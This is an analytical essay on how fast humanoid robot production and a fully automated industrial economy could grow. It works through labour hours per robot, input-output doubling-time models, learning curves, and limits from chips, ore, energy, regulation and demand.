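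At $30 an hour, 24 hours of assembly costs $720 and 100 hours costs $3,000. Robots that did all the final assembly for free would cut the cost of a $30,000 humanoid by at most about a tenth. They wouldn't raise output much either, because 120,000 people is a small workforce for an industry making 10 million complex machines a year. Denain and Rivière think most of the jobs don't need very advanced skills, so companies could train workers while builders finished the factory.

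Manufacturers have given their robots only a small part of the work of building robots. Agility planned to have its Digit robots move, load and unload totes at its RoboFab factory. TechRadar's *They're building each other* describes a 1X factory video in which "a legion of workers" assembles the company's NEO humanoids while other NEOs assist.

### Hours in the whole supply chain

Far more labour goes into the parts. McKinsey puts actuators alone at 40 to 60 per cent of what a maker spends on a humanoid's materials and components. The price of an actuator covers wages at the actuator plant and also the price of its steel and magnets, which in turn covers wages at the mill and the mine. Followed all the way back, a robot's price consists of pay for people and income for the owners of machines, land and companies, plus taxes. Forethought estimates that human labour makes up "very roughly half"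 of the cost of producing physical capital such as machines and factories. The hours behind each robot are then

hours = (labour's share × price) / hourly wage.

If half of a robot's price pays for labour at $30 an hour, a $30,000 robot takes 500 hours of labour to build and a $100,000 robot about 1,700. These figures are illustrative and change a lot with the assumptions.

| Cost of the robot | Labour's share | Hourly wage | Hours per robot |
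|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 50% | $30 | 500 |
| $100,000 | 50% | $30 | 1,700 |
| $30,000 | 30% | $30 | 300 |
| $30,000 | 50% | $20 | 750 |
| $9,700 | 50% | $30 | 160 |
| $9,700 | 50% | $8 | 610 |

The $9,700 is a guess at what it costs Unitree to make a humanoid. KrASIA's *What is the secret behind Unitree's high gross margins* puts the average price of the company's humanoids at about $24,300 in the first nine months of 2025. China Tech Bite's *Unitree Going Public* reports a gross margin of 60 per cent for that year, so production costs were 40 per cent of revenue. That margin also covers Unitree's four-legged robots, so a humanoid could cost more or less than this to make. At Chinese wages, a robot with a production cost of $9,700 could still require about 600 hours of work.

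The hours of labour per robot should fall as output grows, even if people still do all the work. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* assumes that a robot costs about $100,000 at first and that each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20 per cent, as happened with solar power. A thousandfold increase in production, or ten doublings, would then cut the cost to about $10,000 and the labour to about 170 hours. In other industries, costs have fallen by 5 to 40 per cent per doubling. At 5 per cent, a robot would still cost $60,000 and take 1,000 hours of labour after the same increase.

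These totals include engineers, managers and sales staff, whose work doesn't need a robot body. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, the technical version of Binder's argument, separates physical work from office work using the share of production and non-supervisory staff in each industry's workforce. AI might take over the office work sooner than robots take over the rest. Making 10 million humanoids a year at 500 to 1,700 hours each would take the equivalent of 2.5 to 8.3 million full-time workers, most of them outside the assembly plants.

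### Adding robots to the workforce

If labour is the only limit, yearly output is

output = (L + eR)/h.

L is the number of people working in the robot supply chain, R is the number of robots working there, e is the number of people whose work one robot can do, and h is the number of worker-years, of 2,000 hours each, needed to make a robot. Suppose h is 0.5, so each robot takes 1,000 hours of labor and 500,000 people make a million robots a year. If e is also 0.5, a million robots can do as much work as those 500,000 people, so adding them to the supply chain doubles output to 2 million a year.

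The value of e is very uncertain. The humanoid in the earlier cost example runs for 4,800 hours a year at a third of human speed, so it does the equivalent of 1,600 hours of human work, or 0.8 of a worker-year. If one person supervises four such robots at a time, supervision takes 0.6 of a worker-year per robot, so each robot adds only 0.2. With 50 robots per supervisor, each adds 0.75. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* assumes that one robot replaces about four workers because it hardly ever stops. Forethought's figure is six, because it assumes that robots work day and night and are twice as productive as the average worker.

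| What each robot is worth (e) | Robots needed to match 500,000 people |
|---|---|
| 0.2 workers | 2,500,000 |
| 0.5 workers | 1,000,000 |
| 0.75 workers | 670,000 |
| 4 workers | 125,000 |
| 6 workers | 83,000 |

The higher values are for robots that nobody has built, while the lower ones are closer to the robots factories are trying out. Very few robots do such work. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, put the number of Unitree robots in labour settings at probably just over 250. Even if all of the roughly 4,000 humanoids that makers shipped for factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026 were making other humanoids, and each did half as much as a human worker, they would do the work of 2,000 people. At 1,000 hours per robot, building the 54,000 or so humanoids expected for 2026 takes 27,000 people.

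Fast growth also delays the point at which robots matter, because new robots then greatly outnumber the old ones that could help make them. If yearly output multiplies by g each year and no robots wear out, the robots from all earlier years add up to this year's output divided by (g − 1). With a share f of them assigned to making robots, they can supply this fraction of the labour:

robots' share = fe / (h(g − 1)).

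The table keeps e and h at 0.5.

| Doubling time of yearly output | A tenth of robots assigned | Half of robots assigned |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 4% | 22% |
| 1 year | 10% | 50% |
| 2 years | 24% | All of it |
| 3 years | 38% | All of it |

At the pace of 2026, robots would be a minor part of the workforce even if they were already competent and a tenth of them worked on making more. They would matter much more once growth driven by people had begun to slow. This agrees with Denain and Rivière's view that robots would shorten their timelines only after the first few waves of production. Owners may also prefer to use their robots for other work. If a tenth of robots make more robots, yearly production is 0.1 new robots for each existing one, which is just enough to replace robots that last ten years.

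The number of people needn't stay fixed either. Binder expects that a boom in robot-making would probably draw more people into factories at first. Forethought estimates that AI could raise physical output about tenfold before robots took over, by coaching workers through wearable sensors (about 2-fold), running firms better (about 3-fold) and pushing office workers into manual jobs (about 2-fold). The threefold gain from running firms better looks generous. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* finds that the best tenth of plants get roughly 50 per cent more than the average plant from the same inputs, and that better management and similar changes could close only about a third of that gap, a gain of around 17 per cent.

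### Machines that extra hands cannot speed up

The output formula includes only labour. If a machine takes 20 minutes to grind a gear, adding a second worker will not speed it up, and a robot plant with plenty of workers can still run out of reducers. A million extra robots would double output only if the supply of parts and machine time doubled too.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can use more labour in place of machines. At zero, the two are perfect complements, as with one driver per truck, and extra labour adds nothing. Take a value of 0.5 as an illustration, and suppose that labour and machines start with equal shares of the cost. Output, as a multiple of today's, is then

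output = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/N),

where K is the quantity of machines and N the quantity of labour, both also as multiples of today's. Doubling the labour alone raises output by a third. Unlimited labour only doubles it.

*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* finds the same pattern in a model of the whole United States economy after full automation. Making robot labour free, instead of charging for the robots and their computers, brings the first doubling of energy output forward by only about two months, while running existing plant around the clock brings it forward by almost two years. The modelled economy needs comparatively few robots, and energy and raw materials take longer to expand.

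Cheap labour can still reduce the need for machines in some industries. *Part 3* argues that factories now use so much machinery because wages are high. A 1947 steel mill had many more workers than a modern one but used less equipment per ton of steel, so its methods could become economical again if robots did the work for a small fraction of a human wage. *Part 3* also cautions that its estimates rest on small past changes in wages and may not hold for such a large one. In robot production, how far labour can replace machines depends on the part. Extra workers could replace a machine that packs boxes or bends brackets, but no number of workers with hand files could cut a reducer's gears to within a few micrometres.

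### Where robot labour would help first

Denain and Rivière name four ways capable humanoids could help produce more robots: assembling robots, making components, building factories and generating training data. Generating data could come first, because a robot can produce useful data while it is still slow and makes mistakes. According to Multiplier's *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a lack of data seems to limit robot manipulation more than a lack of computing power, since the largest manipulation models train with only about 1 per cent of the computing power used for leading models in other fields.

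In the output formula, better training raises e. If a million robots went from doing half a worker's output each to three quarters, the gain would equal adding 500,000 robots at the old level, and it could come from a software update. But more robots don't automatically produce more training data. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 463*, describes ENPIRE, an NVIDIA project in which AI coding agents improve robot policies by testing them on real robots. Larger groups of agents, such as groups of eight, reached good solutions sooner, but the robots spent a smaller share of their time working as their number grew, because they stood idle while the agents read logs, wrote code or waited for the language model.

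Component plants come next, and they account for most of the hours. Robots there could load machines, move trays of parts and pack finished ones, which are jobs humanoids already do in a few car-parts factories. The largest gain might come from running machines overnight. A gear plant that runs for 16 hours a day because it can't staff a third shift would produce up to 50 per cent more gears if robots kept the same machines running for 24. This would ease the shortage of machine time as well as labour. A plant that already runs day and night would gain nothing this way, and if a robot jammed a grinder overnight, the machine might stay idle until a technician arrived.

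Robots would probably take over construction later, because building sites change every day and much of the work is heavy or irregular. Construction also takes little labour per robot. If 40,000 people spent a year building plants that then made 10 million humanoids a year for ten years, that would be less than an hour of construction work per humanoid.

The benefit would be faster construction. *Part 1* suggests that crews of robots working around the clock could put up a large industrial building in three to six months, compared with about six months at best today. A plant with a capacity of 10,000 robots a year would make about 3,300 more robots if it opened four months early, and the next plant would bring the same gain. *Part 3* points out that adding workers can't speed up some steps. Concrete has to harden, furnace linings have to cure, and a new chip plant needs time to reduce its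 share of faulty chips.

### One task in 20

For a long time there will be work that robots can't do. Binder argues that this matters less than it seems, because people freed from the automated tasks can move to the remaining ones. By his reasoning, if people still have to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. He expects that someone will probably have automated the last tasks by then.

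The arithmetic is right if the 20 tasks take equal time. The limit depends on the remaining task's share of working hours, so if that task takes a fifth of the hours, the limit is 5-fold. The same limit applies to the example of a million robots doubling output. There, robots supply half the labour needed to make 2 million robots, which is possible only if they can do half the work, measured in hours, throughout the supply chain. If they could do only a quarter of it, the 500,000 people could support production of at most about 1.3 million robots a year, however many robots were available to work.

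Binder's argument also depends on people being able to switch. Let u be the share of hours that still needs people, and m the share of freed workers who can do that work. Output can then grow by a factor of

(u + m(1 − u))/u

before people run short.

| Freed workers who can do the remaining work | Remaining work is 5% of hours | Remaining work is 20% of hours |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20-fold | 5-fold |
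| Half | 10.5-fold | 3-fold |
| One in ten | 2.9-fold | 1.4-fold |
| None | No growth | No growth |

*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) gives a reason to expect a low m in some jobs. When automation removes the simpler tasks in an occupation, the remaining work demands more expertise and fewer people qualify for it. More people can do the remaining work if automation removes the hardest tasks instead.

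Both could happen in robot-making. Threading cables through a humanoid's shoulder is hard for a robot, but a factory can teach many people to do it, and AI coaching could shorten the training. Repairing a precision grinder or a chip-making machine takes years of experience. Someone also has to be near the machine when it breaks, so an idle packer in Ohio can't help a gear plant in Suzhou. The law may reserve other jobs, such as signing off electrical work, for people with a licence.

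Several economic models put a similar limit on partial automation. In one by the economists Jones and Tonetti, every task is essential, so total output stays finite even if some tasks are done in infinite amounts. They call the tasks that limit output "weak links". Growiec, in *Automation, Partial and Full*, finds that automating some steps of a complex task raises the demand for human work in the others, and that this bottleneck disappears only when machines can do the whole task. Binder accepts that there is a limit but thinks it is high enough to allow a great deal of growth first. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* similarly argues that partial automation can produce a temporary burst of growth, even though the slowest task sets the long-run growth rate.

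Binder's case is fairly strong where the work left for people needs only common skills. At 1,000 hours per robot, making 10 million humanoids a year takes 5 million worker-years. If people still did a twentieth of that work, it would take 250,000 of them, and other industries could supply that many assemblers whether or not robots had freed them from their old jobs. The case is much weaker where the work needs scarce skills. If the 250,000 had to be repair technicians with three years of training, output three years from now would depend on how many people started training today, and companies would have to pay for that training before they knew whether the robots would sell.

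## How fast a fully automated industry could double

If robots could also repair the grinders and do every other job in the mines, mills, power stations and building sites that humanoid production depends on, a shortage of people would no longer limit output. The industry could make its own workers, but it would still need machines, buildings, energy and materials. Its growth would therefore depend on how quickly it could use the ones it had to produce more.

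If every part of a fully automated industry grows at the same steady rate, its yearly output and its stock of robots double in the same time. At a continuous growth rate of g a year, doubling takes about 0.69/g years.

### Forethought's two estimates

In their 2025 note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar divide the growth of automated industry into three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which they expect to raise output roughly tenfold. Robots then replace the workers and make more robots. Finally, very small machines (nanotechnology) do the building, because small things can reproduce faster than large ones. Davidson and Hadshar make two estimates of how fast industry could double at the start of the robot stage, assuming today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to run it.

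One estimate of the doubling time compares the value of factories with the value of what they make. In 2022, American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. At that rate, they would take about 2.1 years to produce as much value as they hold in capital. Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could shorten this by a factor of two to four, and that running day and night would more than offset the cost of replacing human labour. They estimate a doubling time of about a year or less.

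The other estimate is based on how long a humanoid would take to earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. If a robot does the work of six people, as Forethought assumes, its work is worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for another robot in five months.

That price is too low for a fast-growing industry, because it normally covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that made the robot. Suppose $30,000 of the price covers buildings and machines that last ten years. An industry that doubles in D years must pay for its new factories in D years instead of ten, which raises that part of the cost to $300,000/D. The robot's earnings then cover the whole cost after about 15 months. Davidson and Hadshar also expect heavy penalties for building factories in weeks, so they lengthen their estimate to one or two years. They then shorten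 it to about a year or less, because AI could do the thinking that may account for half of a robot's cost. They trust this estimate less than the one based on factories.

The note has two errors that matter to anyone reusing its numbers. It gives the manufacturing figures in billions, but *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* puts America's private plant and equipment at about $27 trillion, so Davidson and Hadshar must have meant trillions. A summary table also inverts both ratios, though the worked examples use them correctly. The table's formulas would give about six months for the factories and 2.4 years for the robots.

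The note also gives two estimates for the first doubling, around a year in the main text and "a few years" at the end of an appendix. The calculations support about a year, so the longer figure may include a margin for error. Davidson and Hadshar mention that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years. But unlike an industry that had to reproduce everything, those industries could draw steel, power and workers from a much larger economy.

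Dividing capital by yearly output is also a crude way to find a growth rate. If manufacturers put all new capital to work immediately, compounding would shorten the 2.1 years to about 17 months. If a tenth of the capital also wore out each year, doubling would take about 22 months. And factories buy ore, electricity and transport from other industries, which need a lot of capital of their own.

### An economy with one product

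Binder follows these purchases through the whole economy. A version with a single product shows how his method works.

A simple model of the economy has one product that can serve as material, machine or robot. Making one unit a year uses up *a* units as materials and energy and requires *k* units in place as machines and robots, a fraction *d* of which wears out each year. If nobody consumes anything, the remaining 1 − *a* units can all become new machines and robots. To grow at a rate *g*, the economy needs *k*(*g* + *d*) units a year to expand its stock of machines and robots and replace those that wear out.

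Building and installing machines takes time. If it takes T years, the economy has to start today on the machines it will need when it is e^(gT) times larger. The growth rate is therefore the value of g that satisfies

k(g + d)e^(gT) = 1 − a.

If a = 0.4, k = 0.8, d = 0.1 and there is no delay, then g = 0.6/0.8 − 0.1 = 0.65, and the economy doubles in about 13 months. With a delay, the equation has no such simple solution, but a computer can find g by trial and error.

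| Time to build and install machines | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 13 months |
| 6 months | 17 months |
| 1 year | 21 months |
| 2 years | 27 months |

A two-year delay doesn't add two years to each doubling, because the economy keeps starting new projects before the old ones are finished. But the unfinished projects tie up materials that could otherwise be producing something.

Running the machines for more hours lowers k, because the economy gets more output from the same stock. If they ran for 50 per cent more hours, the doubling time with a six-month delay would fall from 17 months to 12. The robots would have to keep the machines supplied and repaired.

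### Binder's 402 industries

A real economy needs a separate equation for each product. Most of the numbers come from an input-output table, which records what each industry buys from every other industry to make its product. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His projection was within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder.

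Binder uses the American tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, and government records of each industry's buildings and equipment. (The more technical *Part 1* uses 398 of them and adds two new ones, for robots and computing.) Each industry has to make enough to cover what all the industries use up, what wears out, and what they need to expand. Von Neumann, who also designed the self-copying automata, worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together and the relative size each one needs.

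In the economy that grows fastest, construction makes up 19.5 per cent of output, compared with 4.7 per cent today. Machinery makes up 17.1 per cent instead of 1.1, and basic metals 6.7 per cent instead of 0.6. Robot manufacturing takes only 1.4 per cent and data centres 0.5 per cent. Robots were also a small part of NASA's lunar seed factory, at a few tons of a much heavier system.

*Part 1* gives growth rates for different working hours and adds complications one at a time. The table converts these rates into doubling times. "Wartime hours" means that plants run around the clock except for maintenance and tool changes, and "every hour" means that they never stop.

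| What the calculation includes | Present hours | Wartime hours | Every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| Plus the cost of robots and computers | 15 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| Plus dearer mining and energy | 16 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| Plus delays of 1 month for equipment and 6 for structures | 18 months | 14 months | 9 months |
| Plus an economist's model of how much people would consume | 36 months | 26 months | 15 months |

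Binder expects a robot economy to operate somewhere between wartime hours and around the clock. At those hours, and with everything reinvested, it would double in 9 to 14 months. This agrees with his headline estimate of about a year, or well under two years with construction delays. A coarser version of the model gives similar results for other rich countries. He couldn't find reliable data for China, but expects it to grow somewhat faster because its industry uses more labour and less machinery.

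People will probably want some of the output for themselves. Binder says an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. That is about twice the 10.5 months in the table for wartime hours with the cost of robots included, so the figure seems to leave out construction delays and more expensive mining. With both included, reinvesting half the growth would give a doubling time of about 28 months.

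In *Part 1*, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and the amount of computing lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18 at wartime hours, although Binder also says that robots and chips could cost ten times as much without significantly affecting growth. The central case assumes a $30,000 robot that replaces four workers. The well-supervised robot in the earlier cost example replaced only three quarters of a worker, so at the same price per robot, the same work would cost about five times as much. An economy staffed by such robots could still grow quickly, but noticeably more slowly than at the headline rate.

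### Starting from today's economy

The one-year figure applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* covers how long it would take to reach that mix from today's economy, which produces a lot of consumer goods and services but few machine tools.

A small start would only modestly delay the doubling of total output. In a simple calculation, output would double in about five years if investors put 13 per cent of the country's income into a separate automated industry each year, and in about twelve if they put in only 0.1 per cent. With the lower investment, the industry starts 130 times smaller, but an industry that doubles every year grows 128-fold in seven years, so the delay is only about seven years.

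*Part 2* then models 71 industries separately and keeps consumption at or above today's level. It uses energy as the main measure of growth, because every industry needs energy and power stations take a lot of capital to build. Output of machinery and basic metals doubles within months, since both start small. Energy output takes about four years to double with realistic construction delays. If half the economy's income goes into investment and new capital takes half a year to come into use, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3.

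In *Part 2*, the number of robots grows sooner than energy production does. It passes 20 million about four years after full automation and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth year if plants run around the clock. By its own account, its figures for the early years are broadly comparable with Epoch AI's range for robot production in 2030. But *Part 2* treats a robot as a $30,000 blend of products from existing industries, so it can't test whether reducer makers could expand that fast.

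Davidson and Hadshar expect existing buildings and equipment to speed up the first robot doublings, which is reasonable for car plants. For the whole economy, *Part 2* finds that converting them would save at most a few months, because people still need most of them and much of the rest is housing. Its timetable is optimistic in one respect, because it assumes a planner who chooses every investment in advance and knows exactly what each industry will need. Real investors would sometimes build the wrong plants or wait to see what competitors did.

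### How later doublings could speed up

Binder's one-year figure assumes that technology stays fixed, so it leaves out learning curves, in which costs fall as production grows. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many times production must double for costs to halve.

| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
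| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |

They found no trustworthy figure for robots. They reason that if robots and the machines that make them cost half as much, the same industry can make twice as many, so its growth rate doubles. They expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot stock.

If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate stays constant, ten doublings take ten years and multiply the stock about a thousandfold. If the growth rate itself doubles after every five doublings of the stock, the ten doublings take 7.5 years. They take 5.4 years if it doubles after every three, and about two years if it doubles after each one.

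This reasoning holds only if construction speeds up too. In the one-product economy, cheaper machines mean a lower k.

| Machines needed (k) | Doubling time with no delay | Doubling time with a 6-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13 months | 17 months |
| 0.4 | 6 months | 10 months |
| 0.2 | 3 months | 6 months |
| 0.1 | 1.4 months | 4 months |

Halving the cost three times makes growth nine times as fast without a construction delay, but only about four times as fast with one. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* derives the general rule that once doubling takes about as long as construction, the delay largely determines the growth rate, and cheaper machines help much less. A forecaster who applies a learning curve to robot prices therefore also needs one for the time it takes to pour foundations and install equipment. The price curve must also cover the factories, because cheap robots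 won't help much if machine tools stay expensive.

Some gains don't need new technology. *Part 3* leaves out the offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments that companies need only because they employ people. It also replaces long-lasting machines with cheaper ones that wear out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years makes little sense in an economy that doubles every year, because the economy would be about a billion times larger by the time the machine wore out. Together with the labour-heavy methods of earlier decades, these changes give a central estimate of four to eight months for the doubling time. *Part 3* treats several of them as rough guesses, and expresses the most confidence in removing what only human workers need.

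### Shulman, AI 2027 and fruit flies

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written for years about the economics of advanced AI, is another prominent advocate of very fast growth. *Part 1* contrasts his view with that of most economists, who expect AI to add a few percentage points. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he addresses the objections that physical production cannot double so quickly and that greater intelligence brings diminishing returns.

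*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, appears to have robots multiplying faster than Forethought expects. The interview *2027 Intelligence Explosion* describes it as a month-by-month story in which AI matches people in 2027 and may far surpass them in 2028. Robots then multiply, with the work planned by AI far more capable than any person. The scenario notes that a car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year, and suggests that a robot economy might reproduce itself as quickly. But a car factory buys its steel and most of its parts, so the comparison leaves out the weight of the steel mill, the chip plant and the power station. Forethought's estimate from manufacturing alone has the same gap.

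Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate the fastest doubling time that might ever be possible. They suggest that advanced robots might eventually double in days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Flies do prove that something with a brain can reproduce that fast, but they live on sugars and proteins that other organisms have already made, much as von Neumann's first automaton found its parts in a sea of components. A fairer comparison would therefore include the organisms that made the food, such as the tree that grew the fruit.

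Smaller machines might narrow the difference. A reader commenting on *Part 3* estimates that a self-copying machine shop at one fifth of normal size could double in about five weeks, because most industrial processes speed up as the equipment shrinks. The commenter accepts that ovens and electric motors are exceptions. Precision would also be a problem, because a reducer one fifth the size needs gears cut five times more accurately, and today's tolerances are already a few micrometres.

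### Shortages that the tables could hide

Critics of Binder's method can point out that the tables record machinery in dollars without distinguishing forklifts from gear grinders, so they would not show a shortage of grinders. *Part 1* models its robot industry as a blend of four existing ones (40 per cent machinery, 30 per cent electronics, 20 per cent motor vehicles and 10 per cent electrical equipment) and assumes it has the same capital needs as a car plant. The model does not represent the reducers, roller screws or torque sensors that humanoid makers struggle to buy.

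The averages don't necessarily make the long-run growth rate too high. The American economy's calculated maximum growth rate rises from 0.54 a year when it is divided into 45 industries to 0.61 when it is divided into 398. A growing economy can also build more reducer plants if reducers are scarce. The averages are more likely to mislead about the first few years, when the economy would have to rely on the plants it already has.

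Chip plants are the most disputed case. One reader of *Part 1* expected advanced chip production to be the main obstacle to doubling all physical capital in a year. Binder replied that chips need only a small share of the economy's capital, and that planners could offset the long construction time by starting more plants earlier. The reader answered that this depends on whether extra money can speed up a very complex industry with long lead times. Binder said he doubted that chips would be a bottleneck but hadn't studied the question in detail. His argument works better for a steadily growing economy, which can order plants years ahead, than for a sudden boom, when plants ordered at the start would be finished too late.

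The chip problem also depends on how much computing a robot worker needs. *Part 1* adopts a central estimate that one $425,000 server, including its share of the data centre, replaces about 130 workers, or about $3,300 per worker. The estimate comes from a range covering four orders of magnitude. If a robot worker needed 1,000 times more computing, the computing would cost about $3.3 million per worker, and AI would be far too expensive for most factory work. Binder accepts that such a cost would greatly slow growth, but expects it to fall quickly.

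### Energy and ore

Fast growth uses up the best mineral deposits early. Miners dug copper ore with about 2 per cent metal in 1900, but today's ore has only about 0.5 per cent. *Part 1* estimates that building an economy ten times larger would mean mining ore with about 0.15 per cent. That is close to a threshold thought to be about 0.1 per cent. Below it, copper atoms are scattered through ordinary rock, and extracting them may take hundreds of times more energy.

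This hardly changes the result because mining is such a small part of the economy. If mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed 20 times as much equipment, the doubling time would rise by less than a month. Aluminium could also replace copper in most electrical uses, though the motors and wires would need to be somewhat larger. Cobalt, gold and silver would be harder to supply. Cobalt comes almost entirely from copper and nickel mines, so nobody can expand cobalt production separately. One commenter calculated that getting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces.

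These results reflect the cost of mines more than the time it takes to open them. *Part 1* gives a mine's structures the same six-month delay as any other building. A company that has to find the ore and then build a road, a power line and a processing plant in a remote place may need many years to open a mine. Robots could shorten the building work, but exploratory drilling would still take time.

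Oil would run short much sooner than iron or aluminium. Building an economy four times as large would largely exhaust oil reserves, and in *Part 2*'s timetable energy output quadruples in about six and a half years. Coal would last longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. *Part 1* therefore calculates doubling times for an economy that runs entirely on electricity from other sources. At wartime hours and before adding construction delays, the doubling time is about 17 months with nuclear power and about 18 with solar power and four hours of batteries, compared with 11 with fossil fuels. A commenter objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed, so the doubling time with solar is probably longer.

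Robots themselves would use a modest part of this energy at first. At 1 kilowatt each, *Part 1*'s estimate, 100 million robots would need 100 gigawatts, or the output of about 100 large nuclear reactors. In the long run, energy sets a firmer limit than ore. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoids if each used as little energy as a human body, or 10 trillion at 1 kilowatt each. That much sunlight is about 500 times the world's present energy use, or nine doublings. Yearly doubling on Earth could therefore last only about a decade, even with perfect technology and no public opposition to the solar panels.

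### Regulation and demand

The fastest estimates assume no regulatory delay. In its fast case, *Part 3* assumes that advanced AI eliminates regulatory time and builds at the fastest speeds anyone has demonstrated. Real projects need planning consent, grid connections and environmental approval. A predictable two-year wait slows growth less than two years of construction, because a company that applies before buying steel doesn't tie up materials while it waits. An unpredictable wait is worse than a predictable one because suppliers can't tell when to expand.

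Binder accepts that regulation would slow growth but thinks it is unlikely to stop growth altogether. If one American state banned the robots, investors would build in another, and if the United States held back, China could gain a much larger industrial base. He argues that even an agreement between the two countries would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the technology, and that there would always be a temptation to break it.

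Binder's reply is persuasive for the very long run, but less so for the first few doublings. Only a few countries make the best chips, reducers and magnets, and both the United States and China already restrict trade in robots or their parts. A small country that welcomed the robots would have to import these supplies until it could make them all itself, so governments could slow the early stages without stopping every country. He treats a few years' delay as minor compared with the uncertainty about when general AI will arrive, but people trying to prepare for it might value those years highly.

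Continued doubling also requires demand for the output. One reader of *Part 1* asked who would buy a car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world a wealthy American's living standards would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is between three and four doublings. Cheap production would also create demand for things few people can afford now, such as custom-built mansions. Other readers suggested that companies and countries might keep building beyond that to compete with each other, and demand from an arms race has no obvious limit.

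A tenfold increase would transform the world, so weak demand is no reason to dismiss the idea, but it does make owners less likely to reinvest everything. In the fastest-growing economy, factories mostly sell to other factories. Investors will pay for these factories only if they expect someone to buy a finished product eventually, or if a government places the orders. Another commenter asked whether people who had lost their wages to robots could afford the products. They might share in the robots' earnings through taxes or ownership, but that would be a political choice that can't be predicted from the input-output tables.

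### The assumption of full automation

All these estimates assume that machines can already do every necessary job at a reasonable cost. *Part 1* acknowledges this, arguing that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. Binder argues that people could do the one task in 20 that machines still can't, which would make the assumption less strict, but only if enough people have the skills.

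Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. The person who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum likes Binder's work but thinks it shows that an industrial explosion is possible and "very little about its likelihood". That seems right. The tables show that a machine economy would have enough surplus to double quickly. To estimate how likely an explosion is, a forecaster would also need the chances that robots master the work, that owners reinvest, and that governments allow it.

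Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* explains that basic growth models predict accelerating growth if AI automates all labour, because a larger economy can then produce more workers and machines, as well as new ideas that make them more productive. Binder's calculation doesn't depend on new ideas, so it avoids the argument over whether they are getting harder to find. Epoch AI regards the theory as strong evidence but cautions that bottlenecks missing from the models may also affect growth.

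Binder complains that economists usually answer this question by rejecting the premise of full automation. He cites a well-known estimate that AI would add only about 1 per cent to American output over ten years, and says it in effect assumes that AI's abilities will stay at their 2023 level. His complaint is fair when economists offer such figures as forecasts for a world with fully capable robots. But his own figures are for an economy that can repair its own chip plants. Robots were far from that in 2026, when a humanoid that could plug in one family of connectors at human speed was still among the best in any factory.
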